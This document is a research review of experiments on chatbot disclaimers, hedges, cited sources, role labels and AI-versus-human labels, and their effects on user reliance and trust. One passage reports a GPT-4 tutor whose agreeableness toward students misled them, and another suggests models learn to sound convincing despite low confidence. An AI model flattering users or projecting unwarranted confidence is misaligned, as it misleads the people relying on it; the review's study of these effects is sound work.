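*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of discernment, although participants rated answers rather than used them. The study showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Six answers were true, six contained subtle falsehoods and six obvious ones. In one example, the colour white became a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one. About half of the participants saw a notice with every answer, based on ChatGPT's at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

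The notice lowered the average accuracy rating of obvious falsehoods from 2.56 to 2.30 and of subtle ones from 3.29 to 3.13, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). True answers scored 3.98 without the notice and 4.00 with it. The share of obvious falsehoods that people marked as inaccurate rose from 48.4% to 57.4%, and the share of subtle ones rose from 25.3% to 31.8%. The difference between the notice's effects on true and false answers was statistically significant (p = .008) but small. People also clicked "dislike" on false answers more often when they saw the notice, but they were just as willing to like or share them.

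This experiment is the clearest evidence that a general notice can do more than make people suspicious of everything, but its conditions were unusually favourable to suspicion. Two thirds of the answers were false, so a participant who doubted an answer was usually right, and the researchers asked about accuracy after every answer, which no chatbot does. Participants could also lower a rating without any further work, whereas someone who rejects an answer in real life has to find another one. Nahar and colleagues add that their participants may have been better than most people at telling true from false, and that being motivated to look for errors helps only people who know enough to find them.

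### When the advice is mostly misleading

Two other experiments tested notices alongside advice that was mostly or entirely misleading. With such advice, a drop in reliance looks like an improvement even if people have not become better at telling good advice from bad.

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a notice in a database course at a Canadian university. They gave 199 students a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment worth bonus marks. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the tutor to end each reply by mentioning its limitations and asking the student to check the answer. The model wrote these reminders itself.

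The tutor handled this question poorly. Students had to select every correct option from a list of five that included "None of these", and many asked the tutor whether a particular option was right. The researchers think the model's tendency to agree with users made its replies misleading. After students used the tutor, their scores fell by an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, but their confidence in their answers rose by nearly a point on a seven-point scale.

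Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks on average, compared with 0.14 for those who did not (p = .06). They also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 compared with 1.26), but this difference could easily be chance (p = .19). Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that the reminders improved performance, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Even if the benefit is real, it may have come only from students listening less to a poor tutor.

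Students who saw the reminders wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 (p = .03), perhaps because they were explaining their reasoning or questioning its replies. But longer messages are not evidence that students checked anything. The instruction to mention limitations may also have changed the rest of the model's replies, for example by making them less assertive, so the reminders may not have been the only difference between the groups.

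Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested ChatGPT's current notice on a misleading article. In their first experiment, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. ChatGPT generated the text and the researchers edited it. Participants later rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory, such as that these tax cuts would benefit all of society, and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

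The notice, which appeared after the article, had no detectable effect on trust (p = .109) or on agreement with the statements (p = .638). With only about 100 people in each group, a high p-value alone would be weak evidence that the notice did nothing. But Spearing and colleagues also estimated that the agreement scores were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. This is better evidence of no effect than the medical students' results, which were compatible with a wide range of effects.

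A longer warning lowered people's trust in AI but did not clearly change how much they agreed with the article's claims. Before reading the article, one group read a 174-word explanation of how AI systems pick up human biases and produce false statements. Their general trust in AI-generated information fell, but they agreed with the claims about as much as people who had read no warning. In a second experiment, with 620 people, a 301-word version lowered trust again. Agreement also fell, but not significantly (p = .071).

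In the second experiment, agreement did fall significantly when people read a 77-word correction after the article, which said that much of the article's evidence was wrong and outlined the main criticisms of the theory. When people read both the long warning and the correction, their views did not differ significantly from those of people who had never seen the misleading article. But the correction alone did not do significantly better than the long warning alone, so the experiment does not establish which is more effective.

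Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the source still did not know enough economics to find the flaws in its arguments. The experiments did not include an accurate article about economics, so they cannot show whether the warnings would have made people unfairly sceptical of good information. Participants also read a finished text and could not question the AI about it.

### Why the results differ

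Placement may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. On the logic questions and in the database course, the notice was part of the reply, and both results tended to favour the notice. But Kıyak and colleagues also displayed their notice prominently with the feedback, and it had no detectable effect. The notices inside replies were also more specific than ChatGPT's standard notice, telling people to verify the information and mentioning the model's limitations. Because the experiments changed several things at once, they cannot isolate the effect of placement.

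Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position of disclaimers in a survey of 52 people and found no significant effect on how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so it is doubtful that the question measured influence at all.

None of these experiments tested small print at the bottom of a chat window during a long conversation, which is how people ordinarily see the notice. In all of them, people saw the notice with the material they were judging or immediately after it, so a footer would probably do no better. Notices inside replies have become rare, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' outputs in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025.

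Kıyak and colleagues favour prior distrust as the explanation for their result, and it may account for some of it. But the database students were wary too. Before the experiment, their average agreement with the statement that they trusted chatbots to be accurate and reliable was 3.15 out of 7, yet any effect the reminders had still seemed to be helpful. The medical students could also have become somewhat more cautious, since they changed about one diagnosis in seven.

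The notice may also tell people something they already know. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, and 68% reported having come across them. For these people, a notice can only be a reminder. Reminders can still be useful, as the research on mutual funds showed, but only if people can apply them to the decision they are making.

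The number of times participants saw the notice does not explain the pattern well. They saw it once in the experiment on economics, three times in the medical one and four times in the one with logic questions and jars. The effect was clearest among those who rated GPT-3.5's answers, who saw it 18 times. If people had grown used to the notice within a single session, its effect on this group should have been among the weakest. But half of the group finished in under 16 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after months of daily use. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed notice to lose its effect over time, and suggest varying the wording or showing it only when errors are more likely.

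The explanation that best fits these results is how easily people could check the answers. They could check an answer to a logic question by rereading the question and testing the argument, and they could use what they already knew to judge whether an object is neon green. In both tasks, people who saw the notice became somewhat better at telling good answers from bad. Answers in the other tasks were much harder to check. It is hard to verify the number of jellybeans in a photograph, rereading an ambiguous medical case cannot settle it, and few people know enough economics to spot an invented study. In those experiments, the notice either reduced reliance on good and bad answers alike or had no measurable effect.

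On this account, a general notice prompts people to use knowledge they already have, but does not supply any. A student who understands statistics might look again at a formula from Maya and notice the mistake, while a student new to the topic would doubt every formula equally and have no way to resolve the doubt. This explanation comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways. A proper test would use the same notice with questions people can check and questions they cannot, and with both right and wrong answers to each.

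### What a review and a newer trial add

Blanchard and colleagues are less favourable to general notices. In their 2026 review, they conclude that these show "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they examined, and that more specific information about where an AI tends to fail is more promising. Their evidence on general notices includes the experiments with medical students, logic questions and economics, so their conclusion does not independently confirm those results. It does not include the experiment by Nahar and colleagues or the one in the database course, both of which were more favourable to notices. Adding them would make the evidence look more mixed, but the effects would still be small.

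A trial from October 2025 also supports being specific, although it tested an image classifier rather than a chatbot. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions after one of five introductions to the system. One introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual assessments matched the system's performance. But the set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in their judgements than the introduction did.

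The chatbot experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or advice attributed to ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since released much more capable models. If newer models are wrong less often, a general drop in reliance does more harm, and the remaining errors may be harder to notice. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people shown the notice still failed to mark about two thirds of the subtle falsehoods as inaccurate.

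## Experiments on doubt, sources and known weaknesses stated with the answer

Expressing doubt about particular answers could help users find the wrong ones, which a notice on every answer can't do. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and adds "I'm not sure" to 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. An answer with the phrase is wrong 40% of the time (6 of 15), and an answer without it about 5% of the time (4 of 85). A user who checked only the 15 answers with the phrase could find 6 of the 10 errors.

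As the previous section described, general notices sometimes prompted people to use what they already knew. A phrase expressing doubt would give them new information if it appeared mostly with wrong answers. If the phrase appeared at random, it would be no more informative than a general notice, although it could still change what people do.

### Expressions of doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer unaided. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an invented search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies, with links to sources. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). Everyone could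 search the web.

| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. People without the AI did about as well as those who saw first-person hedges, because the AI was wrong half the time and so helped little.

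The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The gain probably came from extra checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the rest. Half of the answers were wrong, so checking any of them was likely to help.

In an exploratory analysis, first-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the AI got wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions it got right. On these figures, adding the hedge helps only if an answer has more than a 26% chance of being wrong (3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4)). Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right, which puts the threshold at about 43%. The estimates are too uncertain for these thresholds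 to be exact, but they suggest that hedging every answer from a model that is right nine times in ten would lower accuracy overall.

These figures also complicate the conclusion of Kim and colleagues that first-person wording works better. Within each group, the difference between hedged and unhedged answers was larger when the hedges were impersonal. The first-person group did better partly because it was more careful with unhedged answers. When those answers were wrong, this group was still right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw a hedge. Occasionally reading "I'm not sure" may have made people more careful overall, as a general notice is meant to do. Unlike impersonal wording, first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system in future.

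Phrases of doubt have much larger effects when people have little other information. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people in a simulated trivia task relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% that began "I am sure it's". In the medical experiment, a paragraph of supporting detail followed the hedge, and agreement was only 6 to 14 points lower for hedged answers than for the others.

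*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined statements of doubt that match the model's own confidence, measured as the probability the model assigned to its answer. Chatbot users do not normally see this probability. In two experiments, 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o were right.

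The researchers scored these estimates by comparing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right answer had the higher estimate. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. So the probabilities contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

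In the second experiment, the explanations stated that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its real confidence, and people's estimates of its accuracy rose with each step. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated honest wording by keeping only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability. In these cases, people were better at judging which answers were right, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy.

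However, matching the wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. Participants in the medical experiment could look things up, which may be why even random hedges improved their accuracy. Outside an experiment, someone who recognises a doubtful answer can also put off the decision or ask an expert.

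### Explanations, length and sources

Most of a chatbot's reply is supporting detail, which can raise readers' confidence whether or not the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People thought answers with longer explanations were more likely to be right. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

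Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates. The final row also assumes that if Theta were more accurate, people would still follow its right answers as often as they did in the experiment, and likewise its wrong ones.

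| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct answers if Theta is right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct answers if Theta is right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Sources alone gave the best results with an AI that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, people would do better with both sources and explanations, because explanations persuade them to accept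 answers that are usually right.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time after opening a link, compared with 24.2% when they didn't open one and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain all of this difference.

The links in this experiment were genuine and mostly led to accurate pages. When Theta was wrong, they made people more confident in their final answers, at 5.43 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.92 for answers given alone. Kim and colleagues warn that fabricated or irrelevant links could therefore increase overreliance.

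Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted them, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference. Most participants still accepted the contradicted answers, so software that highlighted contradictions might help more people notice them.

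A model can also argue both for and against a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) found that these contrastive explanations reduced overreliance, but people did not do significantly better with them than with a search engine. Showing people the model's explanations alongside search results was no better than showing them search results alone.

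A helpful exchange before the answer can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions from the chatbot about their preferences. Each person then received three replies, two of which broke a requirement in the original brief. People who had answered the questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. Their general trust did not change. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that the questions had covered, perhaps because that part felt settled.

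### Known weaknesses and time to think

Developers can also warn people about the kinds of case that an AI handles badly. The skin-lesion trial in the previous section gave people this information once, before they started. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, attached it to individual cases. They recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, and another saw suggestions from a simulated AI. A third group saw the same suggestions, plus a warning on the 10 of 30 cases that belonged to two types the AI often got wrong. Each warning gave the AI's accuracy for that type of case, 40% for one and 20% for the other.

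On the reviews and the birds, people who saw both suggestions and warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. There was no significant difference on the satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help. Overall, people who saw both were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the suggestions. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warnings.

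The warnings helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warning prevented this. In the fake review task, the warnings made no measurable difference on the reviews that carried them. This is surprising because a review is either fake or genuine, so for the type that the AI got right 20% of the time, people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of its suggestion. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI, so a useful warning may have to include what to do instead.

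This method is harder to apply to a chatbot, which answers all kinds of questions. Its developers would have to find the types of question it gets wrong, detect when users ask them, and repeat the work whenever they update the model.

A designer can ask people to think before they see the advice without knowing where the AI fails. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals. People had to make their own choice before seeing the advice in one design, click a button to see it in another, and wait 30 seconds for it in a third. In two other designs, they saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low.

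When the AI was wrong, people in the three slower designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the advice immediately. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals. Across all the meals, people scored 57% with the slower designs and 56% with the immediate ones, which implies that the slower designs made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The confidence percentage made no significant difference.

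The delay alone would add six minutes to a set of 12 meals. People also rated the slower designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, people said they trusted the slower designs slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them often, but the drop was significant only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. These people also gained more on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. Buçinca and colleagues suggest slowing people down only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, but the system would then need a way to predict when its advice is likely to be wrong.

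### Whether a model's doubt tracks its errors

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose half of a model's answers have a stated confidence of 90%, and 80% of them are right. The other half have a stated confidence of 60%, and 60% of them are right. The model's calibration error is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5 percentage points.

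Expressed doubt helps people find wrong answers only if the model is less confident in those answers than in its right ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this difference, which good calibration does not guarantee. A model that expressed 70% confidence in every answer and was right 70% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its statements would be no better than a fixed notice for finding the wrong answers.

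Earlier language models regularly used phrases of confidence and doubt, but these were a poor guide to accuracy, according to research that Kim and colleagues summarised in 2024. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models may learn to write convincingly even when their internal confidence is low.

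A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first guesses wrongly 18 times and declines the rest, so about 20% of its 88 answers are wrong. The second guesses wrongly three times and declines the rest, so about 4% of its 73 answers are wrong. The notice "AI can make mistakes" would be true of both, but users would have far more reason to check the first model's answers.

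A low rate of guessing does not prove that a model's doubt is well placed. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so readers need to consider the rate together with how many questions the model answers correctly. The rate also does not show whether phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" match the accuracy of the answers a model does give.

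## Experiments on role labels and on saying that the speaker is an AI

Role labels and notices that the speaker isn't human describe the speaker, so users can't tell from a heading like "your statistics tutor" which formula contains a mistake. These words can affect what people do only by changing how they see the speaker. To isolate that effect, researchers give everyone the same replies, or at least the same chatbot, and vary only what they tell people about it.

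These experiments measure three outcomes that can change independently: first impressions, willingness to follow advice, and confiding. For example, the student might find Maya warm but ignore the formulas and never mention the sleepless nights.

### First impressions

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment by Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), who asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group beforehand that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their wellbeing, and a third that it was manipulative and, according to Scientific American, would act nice to sell a service. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from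 the 1960s.

Of the people who heard that the chatbot cared, 88% believed it, and 79% of the neutral group accepted the neutral description. In the third group, 44% thought the chatbot was malicious according to MIT News, but Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives the figure as 24%. People in the "caring" group also rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, and rated its mental health advice more highly. The descriptions had a larger effect on people who used the GPT-3 chatbot.

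People who thought the chatbot cared also wrote to it more positively than other participants did. Its replies became more positive in turn, and the difference between the groups grew as they talked. The description may therefore have raised ratings partly by helping to make the conversations more pleasant.

People accepted a flattering description more readily than a hostile one, which suggests that a label such as "companion" may be easier to believe than a warning. But the hostile description, "manipulative", is a serious accusation, and half an hour of friendly conversation seemed to contradict it. A milder warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is much easier to accept.

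Flattering labels can also disappoint people. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) analysed results from 140 people who planned a trip with what they thought was a travel bot. The researchers told them that the bot was modelled on a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", or gave no description. Trained human operators wrote all the replies without knowing which description each person had read. Participants rated the bot's usability, such as whether it was frustrating or easy to use, before and after the task. All ratings below run from 1 to 5.

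| | Low-competence label | High-competence label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before the task | 2.41 | 3.10 | 2.99 |
| Usability after the task | 4.02 | 3.58 | – |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 | – |

People expected less of the "toddler" and the "teenager" than of the two professionals, but then rated them more highly. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people judge a system against their expectations, and a competent human operator easily exceeds what anyone expects of a toddler. Labels that suggested warmth did not lower ratings in the same way, and people were more willing to cooperate with a bot that had one.

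In another of their studies, people who had not yet used a bot were more drawn to bots whose labels suggested competence and warmth. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to call a chatbot an expert, even if the label later disappoints users. However, the bot in the main experiment performed as well as a person, and a worse one might not have exceeded even low expectations. The researchers also did not test whether the labels made people more likely to follow bad advice.

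Descriptions of a chatbot's inner life have had weaker effects. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) asked 46 people to chat for 15 minutes with a character on Replika, a companion app. Half had read that the character's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", and the rest that there was no mind or emotion behind it. The first group saw more potential for feeling connected and in step with the character (p = .04), but no more potential for it to inspire or fulfil them (p = .57). The result is fragile, because the written impressions showed no detectable difference between the groups in whether people saw a mind in the character (p = .75). Banks and Li nevertheless argue that repeated reminders of a chatbot's nature could harm people who get real support from it.

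### Emotional support from a person or a program

Labels have a more consistent effect on how people rate emotional support. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) compared replies written by AI and by people, some of them falsely labelled. AI replies generally made people feel more heard, but according to USC, the researchers' university, people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. According to the summary of these results in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both were labelled accurately. The AI label seems to have roughly offset the advantage of the AI's better replies.

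In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received AI-written replies, which the researchers attributed either to AI or to a person. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, and they also felt more positive and less negative emotion afterward. They gave these replies lower ratings if they suspected that the person had used AI.

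The difference in empathy ratings was moderate. In the first study, the two groups' averages were 0.34 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 0.34). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 people and found a d of 0.47. Both of Zhao's groups still gave average ratings above 8 out of 10.

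The AI label had the most effect when a reply claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. In Zhao's replication, the label did not significantly change ratings of how well the reply understood the person (p = .078), but it lowered ratings of shared feeling and care. In Rubin and colleagues' work, too, replies emphasising shared feeling and care accounted for most of the effect. This makes sense because a program can describe someone's situation accurately, but knowing that it is a program makes "I feel sad for you" less believable.

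Rubin and colleagues found that people consistently chose a person over an AI for emotional engagement. A more recent paper, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, reports a similar result in its title.

### Following advice

For medical advice, the effects are of similar size. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four exchanges in which a patient asked about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux or agoraphobia (an anxiety disorder). The researchers attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI, or an AI working with a doctor. The last label was the most accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted every answer, the researchers had edited them, and a doctor had checked their accuracy.

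In the first experiment, people rated the advice as less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathic (d = 0.27) when they thought an AI rather than a doctor had written it, but just as easy to understand. In the second, people were less willing to follow the advice when they thought it came from an AI (d of at least 0.31). Labelling the advice as coming from both an AI and a doctor did not remove any of these differences.

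At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. When the advice was labeled as coming from a "doctor", 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for an "AI" and 22.9% for an "AI with a doctor". Neither AI group differed significantly from the "doctor" group. This was the only outcome that required people to act, although wanting to try a service is different from following its advice.

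Developers have to decide what to call a chatbot that gives medical advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested one professional title in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. They showed 1,502 Americans conversations in which someone received health advice from a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse", described as a system custom-trained on medical data. All but the last row of the table cover advice about eating eggs with high cholesterol and about going to hospital with chest discomfort. The last row shows how participants rated the source after reading all the conversations.

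| | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the person should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The human nurse did best, and the "AI nurse" did no better than ChatGPT. Based on the published margins of error, a rough 95% confidence interval for the AI nurse's credibility runs from 0.2 points below ChatGPT's to less than 0.1 points above it, so the title is unlikely to have a large benefit on average. But people who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse, though not ChatGPT, as more competent (r = .18). The correlation is weak, but these people may be the most likely to use a chatbot instead of seeing a clinician.

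The content of the advice mattered more than its source. Landrum and colleagues wrote one version that matched common sense and one that was surprising but accurate. People's agreement that the person should follow the advice was 0.28 points lower for the surprising version, about twice the gap between the human nurse and either AI, so people marked down good advice for being unexpected. The result gives some support to the earlier finding that labels did not change the effect of AI-written policy messages, since readers in both experiments could judge what the message said.

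Neither medical experiment measured reliance. Participants judged what an invented patient should do, or how willing they would be to follow someone else's advice, and faced no consequences. Landrum and colleagues excluded people who could not identify the source, as did Reis and colleagues in their second experiment, so those results come from people who had noticed the label. The effect is probably smaller among the general public, which includes people who overlook it.

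### Confiding

An AI label makes support seem less empathic, but it can also make people less afraid of being judged. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 people to imagine arriving late for a job in a bookstore. Participants heard a recording of a rude supervisor and wrote to either a "coworker" or an "AI system" about how it felt. Both groups then heard the same supportive message. On a scale from 1 to 5, fear of being judged averaged 3.00 with the AI and 3.45 with the coworker (d = 0.44). Anxiety was also lower with the AI (3.19 compared with 3.73).

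A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found a similar gap when the human was a stranger at a support hotline. Raveendhran and Foulk ran both experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, when most participants had probably never talked to a fluent chatbot. In 2024, they had 294 people talk to GPT-4o about an unpleasant encounter from their own lives. They introduced GPT-4o as either an AI or a hotline worker. People who thought they were talking to an AI felt freer to express negative emotions (d = 0.39).

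That feeling did not clearly change what people wrote. In a similar experiment with 499 people, the frequency of words for negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness did not differ significantly between the two labels. Counting emotional words is a crude test of confiding, because someone can reveal a secret without using any. The researchers also asked about everyday slights, and shame may matter more when someone has a secret to keep.

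A much smaller experiment points the other way. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes research by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, but they expressed stronger emotions to D12 and rated it slightly friendlier. The questions were about subjects such as work, health and goals, so longer answers were not necessarily more private.

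With only 22 participants, this experiment is too small to show whether people confide more in a human. Most participants suspected both speakers were chatbots, yet still responded differently to the two introductions. A human name and job title may prompt social habits even in people who doubt the speaker is human. The benefits of talking may depend little on the label. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which opening up during a 25-minute conversation helped people whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI.

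Telling people that a chatbot isn't human could therefore make it seem less caring but safer to talk to. That sense of safety would work against a notice meant to discourage people from sharing private information.

### Users who already know

Most of the experiments on human and AI labels compare people who think they are dealing with a person with people who think they are dealing with a program. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows which it is. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a rating depends only on how likely the user thinks it is that the speaker is an AI:

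effect of a notice = (belief after − belief before) × effect of changing from "human" to "AI"

Given the difference of 0.34 standard deviations in empathy ratings, a notice that raised someone's belief that the speaker is an AI from 50% to 100% would lower their rating by 0.17 standard deviations. For a user who was already 99% sure, the rating would fall by 0.0034 standard deviations, which is too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

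The model leaves out other ways a notice could work. The responses to "Sam" suggest that a label can influence people without convincing them. A reminder might also bring a known fact to mind when it is useful, as it did for readers of the fund advertisement. But an experiment that tells people once who they are talking to cannot measure the effect of reminding them later.

Another difficulty is that Reis and colleagues gave every participant a label, so the gap they found might come from "doctor" raising ratings as well as from "AI" lowering them. Removing a non-human notice from a chatbot would not make users think it was a doctor. Khadpe and colleagues included people who saw no label, and they already expected nearly as much as those who read about a professional or an executive. Only the low-competence labels changed expectations significantly. Similarly, telling people they are talking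 to an AI may have little effect if they already assumed it.

Experience may also change what people expect of an AI. In Raveendhran and Foulk's experiment with 499 people, participants rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 before their conversation, and humans' at 6.18. Afterwards, people who thought they had talked to an AI were more likely to report that it was more empathic than they had expected. This is compatible with Rubin and colleagues' results, since a reply can seem less empathic than a human's and still exceed a low expectation. But a user who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year no longer has that initial expectation, and Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that their effects may change as people gain experience.

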